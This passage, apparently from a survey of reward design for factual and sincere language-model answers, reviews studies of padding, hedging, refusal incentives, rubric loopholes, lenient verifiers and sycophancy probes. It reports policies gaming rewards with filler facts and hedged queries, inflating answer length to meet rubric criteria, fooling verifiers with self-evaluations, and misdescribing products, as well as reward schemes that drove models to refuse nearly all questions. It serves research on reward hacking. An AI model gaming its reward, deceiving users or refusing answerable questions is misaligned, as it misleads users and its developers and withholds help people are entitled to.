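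Image captioning shows the same trade-off. *ClaimDiff-RL* found that when a judge gave each caption a single overall score, the policy wrote shorter captions with fewer invented details but more omissions. In the paper's own method, the judge lists individual errors, so a developer can set the balance by weighting them. With all errors weighted equally, captions averaged 2.18 invented details and 0.49 omissions. The method treats invention as more severe than omission, and with much heavier weights on severe errors, captions averaged 1.32 invented details and 0.92 omissions.

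### Adding credit for detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues tried to close off both shortcuts with a reward in three parts:

reward = S/(1 + T) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if the judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)

The first term is precision, with 1 added to T to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, measured by the number of supported claims. For the third, a judge compares the answer with one from the original model and decides which is better overall, taking relevance into account. Answers in the wrong format get −1. The main trained version used λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so it had no separate reward for detail.

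An extra claim with probability p of being supported raises the average value of the first term whenever p is greater than the current S/(1 + T). In the laptop example, the third fact was worth adding because 0.80 is more than 0.62, and the fourth was not because 0.60 is less than 0.66. This rule is sensible for relevant facts. But because 1 is added to T, a claim that is almost certain to be supported always raises the score, and the claims that are easiest to be certain about are often generic.

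| Answer | First term |
|---|---|
| Four relevant, supported claims | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| The same, plus twelve true but irrelevant claims | 16/17 = 0.94 |
| The same sixteen, plus one false claim | 16/18 = 0.89 |

The padded answer scores higher than the focused one even when it contains a falsehood. The relevance term can't fully prevent this, because it is worth at most 0.1. Suppose the judge prefers the focused answer to the original model's but rejects the padded one. The focused answer then scores 0.90 and the padded one 0.94, though the false claim would now put the padded answer below the focused one. With four relevant claims, six filler claims are enough to make up for losing the judge's approval. If a few filler claims don't change the judge's verdict, they carry no penalty.

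One early policy learned to pad this way. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, with different combinations of the terms to see what each one contributed. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

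| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The policy with the highest precision also had the lowest win rate. It still beat the original model on both factual measures, but when Chen and colleagues read its answers, they found that general statements with little bearing on the question had inflated both scores. Adding the relevance term raised the win rate from 43.5 to 54.4 per cent and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. The resulting model was 23.1 points more precise than the original and made 23 per cent more supported claims.

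Judges often favour longer answers, which would have helped the policies that made the most claims. Those policies lost anyway, so the drop in their win rates is probably real. The gains from the relevance term are less certain because no people rated the answers and the win rate ranged from 65.2 per cent on one benchmark to 47.1 per cent on another.

Rewarding precision alone did not shorten the answers here, even though Chen and colleagues warn that it can. One reason may be the 1 added to T. Another may be that the policy started from a fine-tuned model whose answers were already short, with 17.5 supported claims on average.

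### Five methods on one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues reproduced five methods for making models more factual, including Chen and colleagues' method, which they call FactGRPO. The original papers used different models, data and measures. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with each method and tested the resulting models on two sets of short questions and two sets of long-form prompts.

The table shows results for 490 biographies. The last two columns give credit only for claims that a language model labelled relevant. Recall in F1 is S/20, capped at 1.

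| Method | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

No method made the model more factual overall. Only two of the improvements on the long-form prompts were statistically significant, and neither means much. FAITH had higher precision on relevant claims because its answers contained almost no information. FactGRPO's F1 was 0.017 higher than the untrained model's, but the gain is no longer significant if recall is calculated by dividing by 23 claims instead of 20. Both numbers are defensible, since each is the median number of claims for a different pool of models.

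In FAITH, the model's biographies shrank from an average of 274 words to 3, and many were a single word. They had already shrunk to 3 words during supervised fine-tuning on short answers to quiz-like questions, before reinforcement learning began, so the reward was not the main cause.

The reproduction by Amatya and colleagues is weak evidence about whether Chen and colleagues' method works when run in full. They trained for 400 steps, about a tenth of the published training, and updated only a small set of added parameters rather than the whole model. The average reward hardly moved, and precision on biographies rose from 35.8 to 36.9 per cent, compared with a rise from 25.9 to 47.1 per cent in the original paper. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that their run tests a tenth of the budget rather than the method.

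### How much of the filler comes from training

The reproduction by Amatya and colleagues is most informative about relevance. When they filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on a broader set of factual requests, for every method that wrote long answers. These falls are upper limits, because the filter also removed many relevant claims. In the audit, the relevance labels were right for 99 per cent of the claims that the filter kept but for only 55 per cent of those it removed.

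Filler appeared in 36 per cent of FactGRPO's biographies. Amatya and colleagues present this as reward hacking, and they show that answers with more filler received higher rewards. This shows that the reward favoured filler, but not that the policy learned to add it. The other methods that wrote at length had filler in up to 46 per cent of their biographies. The untrained model averaged about 1.4 filler claims per biography, compared with 1.1 for FactGRPO. On the broader requests, FactGRPO averaged slightly more than the untrained model (4.4 compared with 4.0). The reward barely rose during the 400 steps, so there was little hacking to observe. Chen and colleagues' ablations are better evidence that a policy will learn to pad, because the win rate in them fell as the factual scores rose.

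Individual examples show what the reward encourages. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers plan gardens and consider climate and soil. The first term of the reward for this answer was 0.93. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead and scored 0.67. VeriScore also gave separate credit to near-identical claims, such as two statements that the same woman was a community leader.

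A developer could change what happens to irrelevant claims in two ways. With four relevant claims and twelve filler claims, all supported, the options are:

| Treatment of filler | First term |
|---|---|
| Count it as support | 16/17 = 0.94 |
| Ignore it completely | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Count it in T but not in S | 4/17 = 0.24 |

Ignoring filler removes the reward for padding but doesn't discourage it. The last option penalises padding heavily, but it also penalises every relevant claim that is mislabelled. With labels like those in the audit, nearly half of the penalised claims could be relevant, and the policy might learn to leave out useful context. Ignoring filler is safer unless the labels are much more accurate.

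Newer systems judge the relevance of each claim. *Thomson* (2026) extracts the claims from a research report once, then scores each for factual support and relevance to the question. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) requires each part of an answer to be correct and necessary, and uses a rubric to decide what is necessary. It reports a better balance between coverage and overall quality than other rubric-based methods.

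### Two policies that learned to hedge

A policy can also raise its score by making its claims less definite. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, found this in a model that rewrites search queries for a large short-video platform. The model sees the user's query and the last video the user watched, and it writes a clearer query. The main part of its reward is roughly

relevance of the new query to videos that users clicked / its relevance to videos that users ignored

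where the platform's own search model measures relevance. During a pilot, the policy learned to append phrases that named several things the user might have meant. After a cooking video, for instance, a search for "apple" might become "apple pie recipe or apple cake or apple juice" (an invented example). The search model slightly favoured queries that shared words with a video. Clicked videos tended to cover a wider range of meanings than ignored ones, so the extra words raised the top of the fraction more than the bottom.

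A second flaw hid the growing length of the queries. The system cut every query to 30 tokens before scoring it, so running past the limit did not lower the reward. The reward kept improving as the queries grew longer. The team noticed only because it also tracked the average query length and the share of queries that hit the limit.

To fix this, the team added a small penalty for queries longer than 25 tokens and another for those that hit the limit. A query that hits the limit still keeps about 97 per cent of its reward. This was enough because training compares the best and worst of 30 candidate queries, so a small deduction can change which ones count as best. In a test on one week of data, the penalty cut the average length from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens, and the share of queries cut off at the limit fell from 82 to 38 per cent. Relevance scores rose slightly. The team did not report how many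 queries still listed several meanings, so the test doesn't show whether the penalty reduced hedging.

*ClaimDiff-RL* penalises hedging directly, applying the deduction described in the previous section to hedges above a quota of one per 90 words. Hedges made up 1.75 per cent of the words in the captions without the penalty and 0.89 per cent with it. In a 250-word caption, that is a fall from about 4.4 hedges to 2.2, and the quota is 2. The policy therefore seems to have kept roughly as many hedges as it could use without penalty.

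The penalty did little harm to accuracy. Invented details fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption, and omissions rose from 0.76 to 0.80. This suggests that many of the lost hedges were not needed for accuracy, though the test covered only 160 images.

The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* is also instructed to count a hedge as an error when the image clearly settles the matter and to accept it when the image is ambiguous, which is a better rule than the word count. But the policy trained with the same judge and without the penalty still hedged twice as much, so the instruction was not enough by itself. In other settings, the word count would wrongly treat "About six hours" as a hedged answer, because its list of hedges includes "about" and "approximately".

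### Scoring "I don't know"

A reward for factual answers also has to put a value on declining to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns c, a wrong one loses w and a refusal earns a. If the model is right with probability p, answering pays on average only when

p > (a + w) / (c + w)

KnowRL gives 2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal, so a model gets more reward on average by refusing whenever its chance of being right is below two-thirds. If the questions are hard, it could learn to refuse almost all of them. In four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the model ended up refusing 97 to 100 per cent of questions. A fifth run, with a lower learning rate and supervised training beforehand, kept refusals at about 0.2 per cent, so the training set-up affects whether this incentive leads to mass refusal.

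A developer can instead choose a threshold t first, so that the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t. With the same rewards for right and wrong answers, a refusal should then earn 3t − 1. That is 0.5 when t is 0.5, and 1.7 when t is 0.9, a threshold that might suit questions about drug doses. No single threshold suits every question, because the harm from a wrong answer varies.

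The choice of test measure matters as much. The published version of KnowRL raised its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and Amatya and colleagues reproduced the gain, from 2.00 to 5.71 per cent. But this measure excludes refused questions, whose share rose from 10 to 93 per cent, while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500. Measuring accuracy over all questions favours guessing instead, because it counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates and claim counts alongside the scores.

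For long answers, S/(1 + T) gives 0 both to a plain refusal, which contains no claims, and to an answer whose claims are all false. The model therefore loses nothing on this term by guessing instead of refusing, and it gains by adding generic facts after an honest refusal. In the Diego Suarez example, the first sentence was the right answer, but the sentences after it earned the entire 0.93. A fixed reward for refusing would help only if the developer also stopped counting filler, since few sensible values for that reward would match 0.93.

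A reward for refusing can also fail because the model never refuses during training. FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer to each question and is meant to reward refusals when the model doesn't. In the reproduction, the estimator classified between 17 and 56 per cent of questions as unknown, depending on the dataset, but the model almost never refused. Its fine-tuning data contained only short answers. Reinforcement learning strengthens responses that the model already produces at least occasionally, and there were probably no refusals to reward.

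*ClaimDiff-RL* gives a caption a neutral reward instead of full marks when its judge finds no differences between the caption and the reference. Otherwise, a caption could get full marks by being too short or noncommittal to contradict the reference.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) applies abstention to single claims by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each claim in an answer. If a correct claim adds 1 and the penalty is 0.4, including a claim raises the expected reward only when it has more than a 40 per cent chance of being right. The model can leave out a doubtful date and still write the rest of a biography. True filler would still add 0.6 per claim, so the method also requires each answer to reach a minimum relevance score.

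Leaving out a doubtful claim can mislead a reader who assumes the answer is complete. *Think Through Uncertainty* partly avoids this by attaching a stated confidence to each claim. An earlier stage of training calibrates these confidences, and the claim reward applies only to the words of the claims, so the model can't raise this reward by sounding more certain. It could do so with the many judges that give lower scores to text that expresses doubt.

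## Rubrics that ask for substance

A reward that counts supported claims also gives credit for filler. A rubric, a list of weighted criteria for grading a response, can specify what the answer should contain. For the question about the laptop's battery, one criterion might require a figure of about six hours, and "Battery life depends on many factors" would fail it. Policies trained on rubrics learn to meet more of the criteria, but their answers become much longer, and language-model judges that work without the rubric often prefer the answers the policies gave before training.

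### From criteria to a score

A language model usually writes a separate rubric for each prompt. A second model, the verifier, then decides whether a response meets each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for turning these decisions into a reward. Criteria with positive weights describe desired properties, and criteria with negative weights describe undesired ones:

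reward = (weight of desired properties present + weight of undesired properties absent) / total weight

The formula ignores the minus signs when adding up the weights, so the reward is always between 0 and 1.

Suppose the rubric for the battery question has two desired properties, the six-hour figure (weight 3) and the effect of gaming (weight 2). It also has three undesired ones, each with a weight of −2: opening praise, repetition, and material about other laptops.

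| Answer | Desired properties present | Faults avoided | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 6 | 6/11 |
| Gives the figure, commits two faults | 3 | 2 | 5/11 |
| Gives the figure, commits one fault | 3 | 4 | 7/11 |
| Gives both facts, commits no faults | 5 | 6 | 11/11 |

The empty answer scores higher than one that praises the shopper, repeats itself and gives him the figure he wanted, because the two faults have a combined weight of 4 and the figure has a weight of only 3. The empty answer's free credit of 6/11 is not the cause, since only differences between rewards matter in training. HealthBench, a set of medical prompts with rubrics by physicians, subtracts the weight of any faults and divides by the positive weights alone. Its method would give the empty answer 0 and the flawed one (3 − 4)/5, or −0.2, so the order would be the same. A developer could lower the penalties, or count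 avoided faults only when an answer has at least one desired property. The second change would give the empty answer 0 and leave the flawed one at 5/11.

The criteria also have to be specific. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes a prompt for writing rubrics that grade sections of research papers. The rubric writer must name the concrete claims or results that the section should convey, avoid criteria that could apply to any paper, and penalise generic, vague or padded writing.

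### Criteria that a weak answer can pass

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, built a pipeline that looks for criteria that fail to separate good answers from bad ones. It starts with five responses from a strong model and three from a weak one. A language model drafts five rubrics, and the verifier checks the responses against every criterion. Then

strong–weak edge = pass rate of the strong model's responses − pass rate of the weak model's responses

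A criterion's edge is the share of strong responses that pass it minus the share of weak responses that pass it. If all five strong responses and all three weak ones pass "Discusses battery life", that criterion's edge is 0. If all five strong responses but only one of the weak ones pass "States that the battery lasts about six hours", its edge is 0.67. The pipeline keeps the draft rubric whose criteria have the highest average edge.

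Next, the pipeline adds missing criteria through a step called negative probing. A language model writes the weakest plausible response that still passes the whole rubric, being incomplete, vague or evasive wherever the rubric allows it. A reviewer model that hasn't seen the rubric lists the response's concrete faults, and another model call turns those faults into new criteria. If the rubric contained only "Discusses battery life", the weak response could be "Battery life depends on many factors". The reviewer would point out that the response gives no figure, and the new criterion would require one.

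Finally, the pipeline deletes criteria with an edge below −0.10, along with any that a language model flags as easy for an evasive answer to pass. The instructions for flagging them cover three cases:

| What the criterion rewards | Example | Suggested rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | "Does not fabricate data" | Uses the values in the prompt to compute the result |
| Hedging | "Labels any assumed values as assumptions" | States the assumed value and applies it consistently |
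| Announcing a method | "Provides explicit formulas or step-by-step procedures" | Computes a specific result with a specific method |

As the paper describes it, the pipeline deletes the flagged criteria but doesn't insert the suggested rewrites, so replacements have to come from the next round of additions.

In one example, a user's friend has eaten peanuts, his throat is swelling and he can hardly breathe. The user asks whether to "just take over the counter meds". Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied that this was anaphylaxis, while Gemini 2.5 Flash said it could be. Claude's response scored higher on the physicians' rubric, 0.338 to 0.208. But the pipeline had added a criterion against stating the diagnosis with absolute certainty, which put Gemini's response ahead. The pipeline then deleted that criterion and six others, and Claude's response led again. All seven began with "Does not", so an empty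 reply would have passed all of them.

Across eight models' responses to this prompt, the deletions raised the correlation with the physicians' rubric from 0.420 to 0.925. The average gain over four benchmarks was much smaller, with the first round of deletions raising the correlation with experts' rubrics from 0.395 to 0.408. Negative probing raised it more, from 0.362 to 0.388. After two rounds, the correlation reached 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best alternative method.

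Deleting criteria that reward hedging can discourage useful hedges, such as telling the reader that a figure is an assumption. Another prompt in the pipeline partly guards against this by warning against criteria that demand specific numbers or names the respondent could not know, since they would "reward hallucination and punish responses that flag the gap".

Tkachenko and colleagues also used their rubrics to train Qwen3.5-9B. The trained model scored 0.739 against the physicians' criteria on unseen HealthBench prompts, compared with 0.708 for the same model trained on the best alternative rubrics. The advantage remained when two other verifiers graded the answers. The researchers don't report how long the answers became or how they scored when graded without a rubric. Rubric training did badly on both measures in other experiments.

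### A verifier that gives credit too easily

Even a good rubric depends on the verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on medical and scientific questions. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of scientific ones. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92 per cent of both. The panel was not used in training.

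Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria that the policy had newly received credit for were rejected by all three panel models. For example, if the newly credited criteria had a total weight of 20 and the panel unanimously rejected criteria with a total weight of 8, the share was 40 per cent.

| Subject | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
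| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise with the weak verifier in medicine, so the problem isn't limited to the smallest model.

The policy improved at first, even as the share rose. The panel's score for the weak-verifier policy in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 and later lost about a fifth of their gain (the paper's text gives a quarter, but its table gives 19 per cent). The weak verifier's score kept rising, so a developer watching only that score would have had no reason to stop training.

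In about 21 per cent of the wrongly credited cases, the verifier accepted text that was on the right topic but didn't make the specific claim required. This mistake directly rewards vagueness, because "Battery life depends on many factors" would pass a criterion that requires a figure. In 33 per cent, the verifier gave credit for meeting only one part of a two-part criterion. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions.

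The panel is only a stand-in for human experts. On medical answers that experts had graded, the panel's members reached a macro-F1 of about 80, slightly above the weak verifier's 76. But those answers came from GPT-4 models, not from policies trained against these verifiers.

Running three large models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper warning sign. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, collect its answers and calculate

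gap = average log-probability of those answers without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to give the same answers without seeing the rubric as it would give after seeing it. Across the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. However, the gap can't reveal a bad rubric, because its standard for a good answer is one written to fit that rubric.

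### Better scores, worse answers

The strong verifier solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel's three models compare the final medical policy with the base model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

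| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The overall rating fell more than twice as far when the weak verifier did the training.

The rubrics' content is the likely explanation. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, made up 90.2 per cent of the weight, and criteria that require errors or unwanted content to be absent made up 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The policy therefore lost little reward by padding its answers, and each added sentence had some chance of meeting another criterion.

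Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over the same period. To check the link, the researchers compared each prompt's answers across eight checkpoints, so that differences between easy and hard prompts would not distort the result. Longer answers met more presence criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length had almost no correlation with meeting absence criteria. This evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not train a policy on a more balanced rubric to see whether its answers stayed shorter.

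The fall in factual correctness may also partly reflect the length of the answers. Answers that met more presence criteria contained more wrong claims, but the share of claims that were wrong hardly changed. The judges' scale for factual correctness counts errors, so an answer three times as long would rate lower even with the same error rate. The judges worked without the rubric, but they had instructions to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. Long answers tend to do badly under those instructions.

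These results complicate the case for deleting "Does not" criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues defend some of their deletions on the grounds that every example response passed, and they think future responses are unlikely to have those faults. But the examples came from models that had not trained on the rubric. A policy that trains on it may start to pad or invent details because no criterion penalises doing so. *AMARIS* (2026) instead revises rubrics during training. A language model inspects the policy's outputs for signs of reward hacking, such as keyword stuffing from the rubric or gaming length, then decides whether the rubric needs a loophole closed or a higher standard.

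### Grading the sentences that earned no credit

*Eat Your Precision* describes a reward, FORK, that also grades the parts of an answer that no criterion covers. Its authors call the ordinary rubric reward "recall", because it measures how much of the desired content the answer includes. To this they add precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. The calculation has five steps:

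1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence and drops greetings, headings and transitions.
2. A grader decides which units help to meet each criterion. Each criterion has one point of credit, divided equally among the units that help to meet it.
3. The grader sets a threshold, and units with at least that much credit count as necessary.
4. The grader separately marks each unit as correct or incorrect. One false claim makes the whole unit incorrect.
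5. The reward combines precision P and recall R:

reward = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With β at 1, this is the ordinary harmonic mean. A larger β gives more weight to recall.

Suppose the rubric requires the six-hour figure and the effect of gaming, and the answer has four correct sentences:

| Sentence | Credit |
|---|---|
| "The battery lasts about six hours." | 0.5 |
| "You can expect roughly six hours of use." | 0.5 |
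| "Gaming cuts that to four." | 1 |
| "Lithium cells age with every charge." | 0 |

Recall is 1, because the answer meets both criteria. With a threshold of 0.5, three of the four sentences count as necessary, and the reward is 0.86. Raising the threshold to 0.6 cuts the reward to 0.40, because both sentences about six hours fall below it, although the shopper needs one of them. Without the second and fourth sentences, the answer would get a reward of 1 under either threshold.

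The harmonic mean also discourages the policy from saying very little. A one-sentence answer with perfect precision that covers a tenth of the rubric gets 0.18, whereas a plain average of precision and recall would give it 0.55. When the researchers trained a policy on the plain average, recall fell from 32.5 to 26.2 per cent and precision rose only from 53.2 to 55.3.

They compared FORK with several other rewards, again using Qwen2.5-7B:

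- The standard reward measures recall alone.
- OnlineRubrics adds criteria at every training step by comparing the policy's answers with the base model's.
- Universal Rubrics adds two fixed criteria, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and one requiring every claim to be correct.
- Reweighting gives absence criteria more weight.
- Holistic preference drops the formula. A grader compares each answer with one from the base model, considering coverage, necessity and correctness together.
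- Direct precision is a version of FORK in which the grader decides whether each unit is necessary without calculating credits.

The table gives the medical results. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
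| Standard | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Universal Rubrics | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Reweighting | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Holistic preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| Direct precision | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 4,312 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

(The abstract gives the improvement over the original reward as 10.6 to 68.0 per cent, but 10.6 is the figure for OnlineRubrics. The standard reward won only 3.1 per cent.)

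FORK kept most of the gain in recall with answers well under half as long as those produced under the standard reward. With β at 1.25, recall was 35.8 per cent, the same as under the standard reward, and precision was 49.0 per cent. The standard reward did less damage on scientific questions, where it won 38.6 per cent of comparisons and FORK won 61.5 per cent.

Adding a criterion against padding hardly helped, probably because an answer fails it with the first unnecessary sentence, so ten more don't lower the score further. Under FORK, every unnecessary sentence lowers precision.

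Holistic preference is a much simpler method than FORK and came close to its win rate, but it covered less of the rubric. A developer who cares mainly about overall preference might not need FORK's extra steps.

The win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. *Eat Your Precision* used the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues for its main results, then repeated some comparisons with different ones. A version of FORK that fixes its precision criteria before training had a win rate of 20.7 per cent with the first instructions and 88.6 per cent with the second. The standard reward was not included in the second test, so its win rate of 3.1 per cent may be largely due to the first instructions. No people rated the answers in either test.

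FORK also relies on the rubric to decide what is necessary. To check these decisions, the researchers removed sentences from 40 answers, starting with those marked unnecessary. Recall barely fell until they had removed about 40 per cent of the sentences. This shows that the sentences removed before that point added little to the rubric score, but some may still have helped a reader in ways the rubric writer had not thought of.

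### Rules against praise and self-justification

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used rubrics partly to control the style of its model Kimi K2. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), the model compares pairs of its own answers and ranks them against several rubrics. It doesn't add up weighted scores, and it can balance the criteria against its own judgement except where a rubric is mandatory.

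The core rubrics favour answers that are clear, relevant, engaging and free of unwarranted flattery. Two stricter rules are meant to prevent reward hacking:

- An answer must not begin by complimenting the user or the question, as in "Good question!"
- An answer must not explain why it is good or how well it fulfils the request.

The second rule makes sense because the judge reads the whole answer, including any self-praise. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models wrote long self-evaluations that fooled the verifier. Both rules also target text that is easy to recognise and rarely useful, so a mistaken penalty would do little harm.

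A model that judges its own writing may overlook its own faults. K2's developers keep updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and report that this also improves its judgement on subjective tasks. But practice on mathematics may not teach a judge to notice a paragraph without substance.

K2's developers warn that their rubrics may favour answers that sound confident, even on ambiguous questions, so K2 "may occasionally overstate certainty". The rubrics reward a single, decisive answer when the user wants a recommendation, and the rules prohibit disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". The two published rules don't mention hedging, so the full set may be longer or the judge may apply them broadly. K2's training also penalises answers that exceed a token budget, and a length penalty can itself make answers sound more certain. The developers don't measure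 how often K2 overstates certainty, but they suggest that later versions could treat calibrated uncertainty more carefully.

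## Training on signals of sincerity

A reward for sincerity needs evidence from outside the text of an answer, which is all that a rubric grades. Researchers have used what happens to the user afterwards, the activations of a model that reads the answer, and the account that the model that wrote the answer gives of what it did. Training on each kind of evidence has reduced flattery, deception or concealment in some experiments. The three kinds measure different things, and an answer that is true but empty can pass all of them.

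### Feedback after the consequences

In the Marketplace experiment, a reward for satisfaction at the end of the chat taught assistants to claim features that products lacked. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues tried moving the feedback to a later point:

1. The assistant advises a customer, who decides whether to buy.
2. Another language model, the world model, simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the 8K screen the customer needed.
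3. The evaluator sees the outcome and then chooses the better of two services.
4. PPO or DPO trains the assistant on these choices.

An evaluator who gives feedback straight after the chat has to predict the outcome, and the assistant's claims affect that prediction. The world model can simulate the outcome without the chat as input, so the assistant gains nothing by describing a product too favourably.

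The table gives results for Llama-2-7b in the simulated shop. Ratings run from −1 to 1, and buying nothing gives a utility of 0, as before.

| Training | Average rating | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight feedback | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
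| DPO, hindsight feedback | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The human study gave a similar result. People who used the hindsight-trained assistant rated it 3.69 out of 5 before learning the outcome and 3.71 afterwards. Their average utility was 0.43, compared with −0.16 for people who used the assistant trained on immediate feedback, and 23 per cent regretted their decision, compared with 64 per cent. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, but it randomly assigned people to an assistant, so the difference is good evidence for the method in this task.

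The effect also carried over slightly to other tasks. The average score on four tests of hallucination was 0.44 before training, 0.50 after hindsight training, and 0.43 after training on immediate feedback.

A purchase has an outcome that is easy to simulate, whereas the results of financial or medical advice may take years to appear. Liang and colleagues give a limit on the error from stopping a simulation after N steps. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the reward for a step can vary by at most w, then

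error in the difference between two answers ≤ γ^(N+1) × w / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and w at 1, the limit is 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. This assumes the simulation is accurate, which is harder to achieve over 50 steps than over one.

### A sycophancy penalty read from activations

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, corrected the reward model instead of the feedback. Their models date from 2023 and are now history, but the method is simple. They trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the reward model's activations, to distinguish sycophantic answers from others. Its output S is positive for sycophantic answers and negative for the rest, and

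new reward = old reward − λ × S

The researchers trained the probe on about 400 examples. In some, the user stated an opinion, and any agreement counted as sycophantic. Those examples alone would have taught the probe to penalise all agreement, so the researchers added questions with a right answer, where agreement counted as sycophantic only if the user was wrong.

They set λ so that the penalty's standard deviation among answers to the same prompt was three-quarters of the original reward's. For example, if the rewards have a standard deviation of 2 and the probe's scores have one of 3, λ is 0.5. A flattering answer with a reward of 4 and a probe score of 3 then falls to 2.5, while a candid one with a reward of 3 and a probe score of −1 rises to 3.5.

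To test the method, the researchers asked a chat model for feedback on poems and said they liked or disliked each one. The "positivity gap" measures how much more often the feedback became more favourable when they said they liked the poem than when they said they disliked it. When the reward model UltraRM chose the best of up to 32 answers, the gap grew with the number of answers, but with the penalty it shrank. A second reward model reduced the gap even without the penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further.

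Papadatos and Freedman used the penalty only to select among finished answers, so they don't show what a policy would learn from it. They also didn't measure whether the feedback became more useful. In their examples about poems, the alternative to flattery was neutral feedback, so the penalty may favour noncommittal comments.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained a policy on scores from activations, though their target was false claims. They trained probes to predict the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. When one probe flagged a doubtful claim, the policy kept, retracted or corrected it, and another probe scored the retraction or correction. They read the activations from a frozen copy of the starting model, Gemma-3-12B, to make it harder for the policy to game the probes.

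The trained policy made 10 per cent fewer false claims on its own. The reduction reached 58 per cent when the system also inserted corrections while the model was writing and chose the best of 32 candidates for each. The policy on its own averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't improve by saying less. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and the researchers estimate that using Gemini directly would have cost about $344,000.

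### A lie detector that helps to label preferences

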